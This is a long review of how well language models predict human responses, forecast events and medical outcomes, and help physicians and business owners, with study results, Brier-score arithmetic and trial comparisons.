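To replace survey respondents with simulated ones, researchers would need a model that reproduces both the average response to a message and the differences between people. If everyone rates a policy 5 out of 10, the average is the same as if half rate it 2 and half rate it 8, but a politician would want to know whether people were divided.

Lowering the temperature makes a simulated survey less accurate because it reduces the share of minority answers, which are part of the result. In the small chess models, it helped by removing blunders. If 60 percent of people favour a policy and 40 percent oppose it, a model that has learned those proportions will reproduce them at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the split becomes 69 to 31, and near zero every simulated person is in favour. Tuning on human ratings could have a similar effect if raters consistently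 reward the same kind of answer.

*Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2024) described low variation in GPT-3.5's answers. Stanford HAI's *Social Science Moves In Silico* lists further faults of simulated people: biased answers, flattering answers and poor performance in unfamiliar settings. Low variation might also help explain GPT-4's exaggerated effects. If the simulated people are nearly identical, a message that persuades one will persuade most of them, whereas real people differ in what they already believe and in how closely they read.

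Language models have particular difficulty simulating differences between groups. *The AI interviewer* summarises an attempt to repeat 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. The model reproduced 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions. An interaction is when the effect of one thing depends on another, for example when a message persuades the young but not the old. Interactions are often hard to reproduce with people too, so some of the gap may not be due to the model. Still, anyone who uses simulated respondents to decide which message suits which group is relying on interactions, which GPT-4 reproduced less often than main effects.

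Simulated answers can also look realistic before an experiment but fail to predict how people respond to it. A model may have learned from published polls that about 60 percent of a country accepts some claim, but those polls do not show how many people an argument would sway. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) argues this using experiments in several countries. For some interventions, the models predicted an effect in the opposite direction from the one observed in people.

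Further training on people's real answers improves a model's predictions. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. In studies it had not seen, its predictions were 36 percent closer to the real spread of answers. This is still imitation training, but it uses people's responses in experiments instead of what they chose to write online. Even so, *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, a 2026 preprint, concludes that replacing participants with models is unreliable and recommends other uses for the models' predictions.

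### Theory of mind and real reactions

Psychologists use short stories to test theory of mind, the ability to work out what somebody else knows, believes or wants. In a typical story, Anna leaves her keys in a drawer and goes out, and Ben moves them to a box. Anna will look in the drawer, because she doesn't know Ben moved them. Dolan (2024), in *Stunning AI discovery*, reported that GPT-4 often matched or beat people on a set of such tests. The results for GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2 were more mixed, according to *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*.

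Stories like this have appeared in print so often that a model could learn their usual ending. A better test changes a detail so that the correct answer changes too. If Ben sends Anna a message about the box, or she watches him through a glass door, she will look in the box. A model that has only learned the pattern will still answer "the drawer". In 2024, Mittelstädt and colleagues noted that many models made mistakes or contradicted themselves when the stories became more complicated, and that researchers doubted whether models would still do well if the wording changed. Those doubts were about models that developers have long since replaced.

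Even a model that passes every version is only reading about Anna. The University of Turku's *AI can evaluate social situations similar to humans* (2025) goes beyond text, reporting that ChatGPT interpreted social features in images and videos almost as reliably as people did. But therapists and mediators also have to predict how a particular person will respond to what they say next, and then find out whether they were right.

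Few studies have directly tested how well models predict people's responses to the models' own actions. *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (2026) reviewed 113 works on predicting social behaviour. In 54 of them, the prediction depended on what the system itself did, and 24 of those used human data or ratings. Only two directly scored the system's forecast of how people would respond to an action the researchers had assigned it. Both assigned the action at random, so that the system could not raise its score by sticking to actions with predictable results. The review's first search missed both studies, so there may be others. Most of the remaining work scored something easier to collect, such as how a conversation turned out or how highly people rated it, but a conversation can go well even if the system misjudges the other person throughout.

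## Comparisons of models trained on text with models trained on outcomes

Comparing models trained in different ways can help show how much of their performance comes from imitation. The cleanest comparison is between one model before and after training on outcomes, with the same questions and sources of information.

### GPT-4.5 and the reasoning models of 2025

Reasoning models learn to work through a problem before answering by training at length on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. GPT-4.5 did not have this outcome training, yet in October 2025 it was the best model on ForecastBench, ahead of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3. This seems to suggest that predicting text, followed by tuning on human ratings, is enough to forecast well.

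But GPT-4.5's lead came from market questions, where it mostly repeated the price in its prompt. Bastani and colleagues reported that o3 did best on dataset questions, which have no price to copy. The leading models' scores on market questions improved by about 0.015 Brier points a year when the prompt included the price and by 0.036 when it didn't. Copying may therefore have hidden some of the progress, although models without the price also had more room to improve.

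The comparison has other weaknesses. GPT-5 was not yet on the leaderboard because ForecastBench waits 50 days before listing a new model. The models could not look up news, so the reasoning models had little information to reason about. The models also differed in size and training text. Even without these problems, the comparison would test whether practice at mathematics and programming carries over to forecasting, not whether practice at forecasting helps.

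### How a model learns from resolved questions

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model directly on forecasts. They started with a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek and 10,000 Polymarket questions whose answers were already known. For each question they picked a random date while the market was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model then wrote several answers, each ending in a probability, and every answer earned a reward of

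reward = −(p − y)²

which is the Brier score with a minus sign. In one version of the method, training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Suppose four attempts give 90, 70, 60 and 20 percent, and the event happens. The rewards are −0.01, −0.09, −0.16 and −0.64, with an average of −0.225, so training reinforces the first three answers and discourages the last. On this one question the boldest forecast gains most, but over many questions the Brier score favors honest probabilities.

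The usual version of the method also divides each reward's difference from the average by the spread of the rewards, which can undo this protection against overconfidence. Suppose an event has a 90 percent chance of happening, and two attempts give forecasts of 85 and 95 percent. The higher forecast earns 0.02 more than the lower one if the event happens and 0.18 less if it doesn't. The gain is nine times as likely as the loss but one-ninth the size, so both forecasts earn the same reward on average. Dividing by the spread makes the gain and the loss the same size. Because the gain is still nine times as likely, training then pushes the model towards certainty.

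*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proved a more general version of this result for questions with several possible answers. Turtel and colleagues saw the effect in practice. With the division, 39.3 percent of their model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many at exactly 0 or 100 percent, compared with 7.9 percent without it. They also took the questions in date order and used each only once, because a second pass taught the model the outcomes themselves.

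### Gains over the same base model

Turtel and colleagues reported that on 1,265 later questions, the original model had a Brier score of 0.215 and the best trained version had 0.190. OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202 and the market price scored 0.151, so training closed about two-fifths of the gap between the original model and the market. The best version was trained on 100,000 additional questions generated by a language model, and its score came from averaging seven forecasts. The best version trained on only the first 10,000 questions scored 0.199.

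Some of the gain might have been possible without retraining the model. If a forecaster is overconfident, a simple formula can pull all its probabilities towards the middle. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a separate calibration program that did better than training a model specifically to forecast. It recommends comparing the two approaches with equal data and computing power.

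Ye and colleagues' results are harder to explain by simple recalibration, which changes how confident a model is but not which answer it ranks first. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, to research and forecast events using only articles published by the date of each forecast. The model forecast most events on several dates, and during training they scored each forecast against the eventual outcome. On 230 events from March to May 2026, training raised the share for which the model's top-ranked answer was right from 41.6 to 50.5 percent.

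The model's Brier score on these events fell from 0.731 to 0.626. Many of the questions had more than two possible answers, and this version of the score adds up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for every answer, so it isn't comparable with the yes-or-no scores. Giving every answer the same probability would have scored 0.771, only slightly worse than the original model. On a second benchmark, FutureX, the score fell from 0.612 to 0.528. Ye and colleagues also had versions of the model forecast from evidence that another version had collected. They found that training had improved both the search for evidence and the use of it.

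In *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026), training improved a smaller model mainly in calibration. The average gap between its stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 0.185 to 0.128. On 265 questions, without the market price, it scored 0.254 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256 (lower is better). Afifi and colleagues present this as beating the frontier models, but always answering 50 percent would have scored 0.25. The researchers made the questions hard by leaving out those with a market price below 10 or above 90 percent, but the market still scored 0.189. Seeing the price improved the models' scores by at least 0.04, several times as much as training did.

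One of their examples shows a limit of rewarding only the outcome. In June 2026, the trained model had to estimate the probability that Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. It read about the 2024 election campaign and speculated about what Trump might do if elected. It gave a probability of 20 percent, the meeting did not happen, and its Brier score was an excellent 0.04. Outcome training would reinforce this answer as strongly as a well-informed one. Bad reasoning should score worse over many questions, but it takes a lot of outcomes for the difference to show.

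Training on outcomes can also make calibration worse. *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* (Singh, Reddy and Chopra, 2026), a study of forecasts of the chances of winning during American football games, found that rewarding Brier scores damages calibration in practice, although in theory it should produce calibrated forecasts. Each outcome is a single chance event, so it is weak evidence of whether a forecast of, say, 70 percent was right.

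### How far the training carries over

If training on outcomes teaches judgment, the model should also improve on kinds of questions that were not in the training set. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* with an 8-billion-parameter model called OpenForecaster. A program generated about 52,000 open-ended training questions from news articles, most of which asked for the name of a person or place. More than 40 percent of the selected questions at first contained their own answer, and training on uncorrected questions made the model worse at forecasting.

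OpenForecaster gives one answer and a probability q that it is right. Its score is 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong, so higher is better. A correct guess made with 10 percent confidence scores only 0.19, and when the model was trained on this score alone, it learned to answer "Unknown" to about 40 percent of the questions. Adding one point to the reward for a correct answer reduced that to about 4 percent.

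On 302 later questions from news outlets that supplied none of its training questions, OpenForecaster scored better than GPT-OSS-120B, a model 15 times its size. Training also improved its calibration on science and general knowledge tests unrelated to forecasting, which suggests that the improvement in estimating its own uncertainty was general.

Other skills carried over less well. In a smaller experiment, training on 20,000 yes-or-no questions raised the score on open-ended questions only from −0.009 to 0.004, while training on 20,000 open-ended questions raised it to 0.086. Training only on open-ended questions did not improve yes-or-no forecasts. OpenForecaster's probabilities for "A and B" became more consistent with its separate probabilities for A and B, but its probabilities for an event and its opposite became less consistent with each other.

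The benefit of training also depends on the information the model is given. Afifi and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Jeen and colleagues in which training improved a model's score by seven points when its prompts included research and by three when they didn't. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, written with the forecasting company Mantic, seems to describe the same experiment. It reports that the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, which is about level with the best general-purpose models.

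These figures are a company's own, as are those in Lightning Rod Labs (2026), so both call for caution. Three of Turtel's team work at Lightning Rod Labs, which reports that its small model Foresight-v3 ranked fourth on ForecastBench in July, with a Brier Index of 67.7 compared with 69.3 for superforecasters. That would be impressive for a model that runs on a single graphics processor, but entrants in the tournament also see market prices, and the company does not show how the model would have scored without its special training.

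### Language models and fitted models in medicine

Medicine has long learned from outcomes by fitting statistical models to the records of earlier patients. Three studies compared such models with general-purpose language models that had no training on these records. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.3 Instant on predicting deaths in hospital after a brain hemorrhage. *Multimodal GPT-5 for Predicting Poor Functional Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage* (Matsumoto, Ishihara and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on predicting which hemorrhage patients would die or leave hospital with at least moderate disability. *GPT-4 as a Clinical Decision Support Tool in Ischemic Stroke Management* (Shmilovitch, Katson and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 on predicting deaths within 90 days of a stroke caused by a blocked artery.

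| Study | Patients in the test | Language model's AUC | Fitted model's AUC | Patients used for fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuo and colleagues | 435 | 0.861 to 0.874 | 0.913 | 1,016 from the same hospitals |
| Matsumoto and colleagues | 175 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 352 from the same hospital |
| Shmilovitch and colleagues | 100 | 0.89 | 0.70 and 0.77 | Other groups of patients |

The fitted models did best where they had been trained on many patients from the same hospitals, and worst where they had been developed elsewhere. This would be expected if medical texts describe the general signs of danger and local records add what is particular to a hospital. But three studies with different language models are too few to establish the pattern. In the stroke study, only 13 patients died within 90 days, and GPT-4's lead over the better of the two fitted models could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

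The language models were much worse at stating probabilities than at ranking patients. GPT-4's average estimates imply that about 35 percent of the stroke patients would die within 90 days, when 13 percent did. GPT-5 made the opposite error and underestimated the risk of a poor outcome. Matsumoto and colleagues report a scaled Brier score:

scaled score = 1 − (model's Brier score ÷ Brier score of always giving the overall rate)

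A score of zero means the predictions were no better than giving every patient the same risk. The fitted model scored 0.23 and GPT-5 scored −0.17, though GPT-5's uncertainty range includes scores slightly above zero. With the fitted model's prediction in its prompt, GPT-5 reached 0.19, so a doctor would have done at least as well using the fitted model directly. The fitted model had the advantage of training data that showed how common poor outcomes were at that hospital, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning.

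Kuo and colleagues found that a language model's probabilities can also depend heavily on the prompt. They used four prompts, with or without example patients and instructions to reason step by step. The AUC hardly changed, but the number of the 435 patients given a risk of at least 50 percent ranged from about 190 to about 300. Only 86 patients died. The highest number came from a prompt whose example patients had all died, which probably raised the model's risk estimates. The researchers submitted all 435 patients in one batch, so the model might have done better with one patient at a time.

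### Designing experiments with quick feedback

In machine-learning research, people can often find out within hours whether an idea worked. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, compared models with 24 human experts on eight research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. The expert or model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI system wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor. The researchers took the best expert attempt at each task as the human standard and calculated

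compute multiplier = expert's computing time to reach a score ÷ model's computing time to reach the same score

Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate, it would need about 17 hours to reach a score that the best expert attempt reached in 40 hours.

TasteVal doesn't separate the effects of different kinds of training, but one of its experiments varied the feedback. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn didn't let two earlier Claude models see the scoring method or the scores. The models' multipliers fell by more than half, from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Opus 4.5. Neither drop was statistically significant with so few tasks. The experts still had feedback, and their performance might have fallen as much without it.

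Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was due to chance, a weakness that quick feedback can conceal. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored improvements smaller than that variation.

Anthropic's TASTE benchmark scores models on whether they prefer the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers. Human researchers agree with its answers an estimated 77 percent of the time, while Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 percent of the time. Because the benchmark measures agreement with experts rather than experimental results, a model could score below human researchers on it and still be better than experts at finding experiments that work.

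Since December 2025, the leading models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months. Bastani and colleagues estimated that models improve by 0.016 Brier points a year on ForecastBench. These figures don't show that models improve faster at research than at forecasting, because a compute multiplier can grow without limit, while a Brier score can't improve past zero, and chance keeps even the best forecaster's score well above that.

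A small improvement in results can also produce a large compute multiplier. Suppose an expert scores 0.95 after 20 hours and 1.00 after 40. A model that reaches 1.00 in 20 hours has a multiplier of 2, although its score is only about 5 percent higher than the expert's at 20 hours. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models' final scores with the experts' instead, the models' results doubled only every 14.6 months. A closer equivalent of the multiplier in forecasting would be how much less research a model needs than an expert to reach the same Brier score.

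## Trials and field studies of experts who use a model

Hospitals and companies that use language models usually let an expert make the decision with a model's help, and seldom leave it to the model alone. Researchers can compare assisted experts with experts working alone, with the model working alone, or with whichever of those two does better. The first comparison shows whether the model helps experts, and the third shows whether the combination is more accurate than either one alone.

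### How help can leave experts behind the model

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial led by the computer scientist Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Pakistani university LUMS, gave 58 physicians 75 minutes to work through up to six written cases. Physicians who could consult a language model scored 71.4 percent on average, compared with 42.6 percent for those with only conventional resources. The model alone scored about 83 percent, 11.5 points higher than the physicians who could consult it. Access to the model therefore closed about 70 percent of the gap between physicians with only conventional resources and the model.

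An invented example shows why this happens so easily. A doctor and a model diagnose the same 100 patients. Both are right about 52 of them, only the model is right about 28, only the doctor is right about 8, and neither is right about 12. Working alone, the doctor is right 60 times and the model 80 times. Now let the doctor see the model's answers. Suppose the doctor accepts a share a of the model's advice when only the model is right, and a share b when only the doctor is right. Then

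correct diagnoses = 52 + 28a + 8 × (1 − b)

A doctor who always knew which advice to accept would be right 88 times. One who accepted half of the advice at random would be right 52 + 14 + 4 = 70 times. That is ten more than before, even if the doctor can't tell good advice from bad, because the model is right more often than the doctor.

Beating the model is much harder. Even a doctor who never accepted bad advice would exceed the model's total of 80 only by accepting more than 71 percent of the good advice. Ignoring good advice (under-reliance) can therefore lower the total as much as accepting bad advice (over-reliance), and in this example it usually lowers it more.

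*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI system. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the system at the task, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the system was better. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the system 73 percent and the combination 90 percent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the system 73 percent and the combination 69 percent.

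One plausible reason is that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the system. If the pattern holds, combining experts with models will become harder to justify on accuracy alone as models overtake experts at more tasks. The results were more favourable for creating content than for making decisions, though far fewer experiments covered content creation. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and few of them used language models.

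### Physicians working on written cases

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six unpublished diagnostic cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference works. In a follow-up, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), 92 physicians made decisions about treatment and other next steps in five cases that unfolded in stages. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 clinicians the same six diagnostic cases and a version of GPT-4 instructed to work jointly with them.

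The table gives scores as a percentage of the available points. Those in the first row are medians and the rest are averages.

| Trial | Physicians alone | Physicians with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74 | 76 | 92 |
| *GPT-4 assistance*, treatment and next steps | 35.7 | 43.0 | 43.7 |
| Everett and colleagues, model goes first | 75 | 85 | 87 |
| Everett and colleagues, clinician goes first | 75 | 82 | 87 |
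| Qazi and colleagues, diagnosis | 42.6 | 71.4 | about 83 |

In the 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 made little difference, with an estimated gain of 2 points and a 95 percent interval from −4 to 8, so a modest benefit is still possible. The model's much higher score surprised the researchers, but the comparison favoured it in two ways. The researchers had refined the prompt they used for the model alone, while 14 of the 50 physicians had used a language model once or never. The scoring also rewarded thoroughness. Of the 19 points for each case, 12 were for listing findings for and against three possible diagnoses, and only 2 were for the final diagnosis. A model can answer every part in full within seconds, while a physician with about ten minutes per case may answer some parts only briefly. The gap between the physicians' 76 and the model's 92 therefore does not mean that physicians missed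 the disease that much more often.

GPT-4 raised physicians' scores on treatment decisions by 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2). Physicians who had it also took about two minutes longer per case and wrote more, and longer answers tended to score higher because graders did not deduct points for wrong statements. Adjusting for length reduced the gain to 3.7 points, which was still statistically significant. Separate ratings of how much harm the answers could do were similar in both groups.

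These physicians did about as well as GPT-4 alone, but GPT-4 is now an old model. In Brodeur and colleagues' test, o1-preview scored about twice as high on the same five cases. A physician using o1-preview would have to accept far more of its advice to match its score.

The two trials also differed in the information physicians received and in how graders scored them. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review from October 2026, therefore warns against concluding that models help with treatment but not with diagnosis. Physicians in both later trials improved at diagnosis, which supports the warning. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, still concluded that AI does not improve open-ended diagnostic reasoning, but counted the 2024 trial as the only randomised one.

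The Pakistani physicians gained most, but they also had much more room to improve because their unaided scores were far below the Americans'. Every physician in the trial had received AI training, including those who then worked without the model, so the trial measured the effect of access among trained physicians, not the effect of the training. According to the trial's abstract, however, the Pakistani physicians' larger gain is a sign of how much doctors need AI training.

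### A system built for joint diagnosis

Everett and colleagues suspected that ordinary ChatGPT was a poor aid to physicians because nothing in its design made them compare its reasoning with their own. In their system, the clinician and the model each assess the case. The model then writes a table of the diagnoses, with who proposed each one and the points for and against it. The clinician can question the model before giving a final answer.

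Clinicians who saw the model's assessment first scored 9.9 points higher than unaided clinicians. Those who wrote down their own answers before seeing it improved by 6.8 points. The unaided scores came from these first answers, so some of the 6.8-point gain could reflect a second look at the case rather than the model's help. The clinicians who saw the assessment first answered only once, and they gained at least as much.

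Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the 2024 trial to the joint design, because the cases and scoring were the same and the model alone did about equally well in both trials. This is plausible but not proven, because the clinicians in the newer trial had more experience with AI and none of them used ordinary ChatGPT for comparison.

Whether the clinician or the model answers first, the first answer can bias the second. People who see a number or an opinion before forming their own tend to stay close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Having the clinician answer first avoids this, but in this trial the model's answers then stayed close to the clinician's. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time when the clinician had gone first, and 3 percent when the model had. Instructing the model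 to disregard the clinician's answer did not always work.

A model is less likely to propose the right diagnosis if it has just read a doctor's wrong one. In the trial, clinicians pasted their answers into the same conversation as the case, so the model always saw them. A program could avoid this problem by collecting both the doctor's and the model's assessments before showing either one to the other.

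Whether the clinician or the model went first made no clear difference to the overall score, but clinicians scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps when the model went first. When a model outscores most of its users, the risk that they anchor on its answer may be a smaller problem than the risk that it anchors on theirs.

### Wrong advice and ignored advice

Because models sometimes give bad advice, researchers have planted errors in the models' suggestions to test the effect on experts. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes one such trial. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked on six invented cases and were free to consult GPT-4o. For one group, the researchers inserted serious clinical errors into GPT-4o's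 suggestions. About 70 percent of the participants consulted the model, and the physicians who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower.

Twenty hours of training therefore did not fully protect them. But the comparison group received good advice, so part of the difference could be due to that advice helping them. A third group with no advice would have shown how much the errors worsened physicians' performance. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that had such a baseline, and wrong AI advice reduced their accuracy significantly below it. The review adds that trainees and non-specialists are more likely to agree with wrong advice. Explanations do not reliably help, according to the review, and a fluent one can make a wrong answer more convincing.

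Trials with planted errors measure how vulnerable physicians are to bad advice, but not how often advice makes their answers worse in ordinary use. Everett and colleagues' trial gives some idea of how often that happens. After clinicians saw the model's second opinion, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Most of the scores that fell dropped by one point, and more than half of those that rose gained two or more.

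Experts also make the opposite mistake when the advice is perfect. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) asked 51 American cancer specialists how long three invented lung cancer patients would live. The researchers counted an estimate as accurate if it was within a third of the figure from a prognostic index, which they had adjusted after consulting specialists. The participants then saw a prediction from an imaginary algorithm and answered again.

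The share of accurate estimates rose from about 55 to 76 percent. The researchers had written the predictions to match the answer key, so the study tested whether specialists would use the right answer when they had it. If the key was 21 months, for example, the prediction might be 18 to 24 months. Number ranges like this improved accuracy, but there was no measurable improvement when the prediction only described a patient's prognosis as good or poor compared with the specialist's other patients.

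Although their estimates improved, the specialists were hardly more likely to recommend palliative care or a conversation about the patient's wishes. They may have thought these patients needed both whatever the exact prognosis, in which case a more accurate forecast would have had little effect on their recommendations.

### Forecasters and business owners

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) had 991 people forecast six events with the help of a language model. One assistant had instructions based on the habits of superforecasters, and another was instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group used a weaker model that gave no forecasts. Both assistants improved accuracy by about a quarter compared with the control group, even though the second was designed to be bad at forecasting.

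The overconfident assistant may still have supplied useful facts and arguments, which people could use without accepting its probability estimate. The quality of the advice probably mattered too, though six questions are too few to be sure. When the researchers left out one question with unusual results, the better assistant improved accuracy by roughly 40 percent and the overconfident one by just under 30 percent.

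The participants were not expert forecasters, so the result may not apply to superforecasters, whose accuracy the best AI systems now roughly match. For superforecasters, the more useful question is whether they can improve the system's forecast. They might do so even if their own forecasts were less accurate, just as combining a model's forecast with a market price can improve on the price even when the model alone does not.

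Business advice can be judged by whether the business makes more money. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave a randomly chosen group of small business owners in Kenya access to a GPT-4 adviser through WhatsApp. The adviser had no effect on average business performance. But owners whose businesses had been doing well before the trial did about 15 percent better with the adviser, while those who had been struggling did about 8 percent worse.

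Both groups asked for advice, but the weaker owners seem to have asked about harder problems. They may also have been worse at judging which suggestions suited their business. A doctor who follows advice at random from a better diagnostician still gains, but a shop owner can lose money on a reasonable suggestion that is wrong for that shop. The average result in this trial hid opposite effects in the two groups, and most of the trials of physicians were too small to detect a split of this kind.

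### Error rates and patient outcomes in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have about three years of medical training. In 2025 it tested AI Consult, a program that sends the patient's record to GPT-4o as the officer fills it in. The program shows a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow mark if it has advice the officer might want to read, and a red alert that the officer has to read before continuing.

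*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared officers with and without AI Consult across 39,849 visits. Physicians who reviewed records from both groups found that officers with AI Consult made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. That is one fewer diagnostic error for about every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that the physicians found a diagnostic error in about a third of visits without AI Consult and a treatment error in more than half.

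Patients did not report a clear benefit. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of those whose officer had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Penda and OpenAI employees carried out the study. The reviewers saw only what officers had written down, so a program that prompts officers to document their work better could reduce the errors visible in the records more than it changes the care. When Korom and colleagues used GPT-4.1 instead of physicians to review the records, the improvement looked even larger, which is a reason for caution about using models to grade work done with a model's help.

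Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then ran a trial in the same network with patient outcomes as the main measure. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the control group.

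After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the difference reversed direction, with the odds of failure 23 percent lower in the AI group (95 percent interval from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher). This probably happened because the clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another supplied 90 and 585. If failures are more common at some clinics, the raw percentages partly reflect differences between clinics. The adjusted result is more informative, but it is also compatible with no effect. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the program's effect was between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

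As in the earlier study, the records looked better. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had AI Consult. But the trial found no difference in the correct use of antibiotics for fever, in new diagnoses of high blood pressure or in the treatment of malnutrition.

The program may have improved the notes more than the care. It may also have improved the care in ways the trial could not detect, because about 98 percent of patients did well either way. Most coughs and fevers go away even if the officer writes down the wrong diagnosis. Simulations run after the trial suggested that detecting a modest effect on hospital admissions and deaths would require more than 100,000 patients.

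The officers could also have used the program more. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its red alerts and found about 92 percent of them mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent. The experts thought the officer's response was unjustified 71.6 percent of the time. By that standard, which is again expert opinion, relying too little on the program was a much bigger problem in these clinics than relying on it too much.

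### What reviewers of the notes cannot see

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of whether better notes mean better care. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, community health workers examined 660 patients and wrote a plan for each, which they could revise after receiving comments from a language model. A physician then examined and treated each patient. The health workers' plans did not affect anyone's treatment, but the physician later compared the original and revised plans without being told which was which.

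The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54 percent of patients after seeing the model's comments, and in 95 percent of visits they said the model had helped them provide better care. But the physicians who had met the patients saw almost no improvement. They found errors in 64 percent of the original plans, and the model's comments reduced that by an estimated 0.9 percentage points, well within chance. Revised plans left out slightly fewer medicines and instructions but included more tests that were useless.

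Academic physicians also reviewed the written plans for 59 of the patients. They judged that the model's help had reduced the share of plans with an error by 15.8 percentage points, while the physicians who had treated those patients judged the reduction to be 3.6 points, which could be due to chance. Much of the disagreement was about high blood pressure, where the academics gave more credit for the extra treatment the model had recommended. The academics may have known more about long-term risks, or the treating physicians may have doubted that these particular patients would benefit.

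Laboratory tests offered a check that did not depend on either group's opinion. With the model's help, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more unnecessary tests for anemia and urinary infections. They did not find significantly more patients with any of the three conditions. The physicians were an imperfect standard. Like the health workers, they failed to order an anemia test for nearly all of the roughly 11 percent of adults who had the condition.

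The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient. Its recommendations on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's decisions as towards them. Health workers followed about a third of all recommendations, and picked the helpful ones only slightly more often than they would have by chance. In the invented example, accepting advice at random helped because the model was right more often than the doctor. If only half of the recommended changes are improvements, accepting a random third of them changes many plans but does little to improve them overall.

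This result weakens the case for keeping a person in charge as a safeguard, at least when that person knows less than the model's critics. It also casts doubt on the large drop in errors that reviewers found in Nairobi, because those reviewers also worked from notes. But the two settings differ, because Penda had spent months adapting its prompt to Kenyan guidelines and to what its clinics could do, and it wanted alerts only for problems that mattered.

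### Designs that changed how people used advice

Penda's first version of AI Consult ran only when the officer clicked a button. Officers used it in only about 60 percent of visits and often ignored correct advice. The second version checked every visit automatically. In early tests, the advice arrived as the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back, so Penda moved the check to the moment when an officer finished a section of the record.

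The program at first issued a red alert for every gap in a patient's history, which risked teaching officers to dismiss them all, so Penda reserved red for more serious problems. Korom and colleagues report that the program reduced errors more after managers began encouraging officers to use it. None of these changes was tested separately, and in the randomised trial officers still did not use a lot of the good advice.

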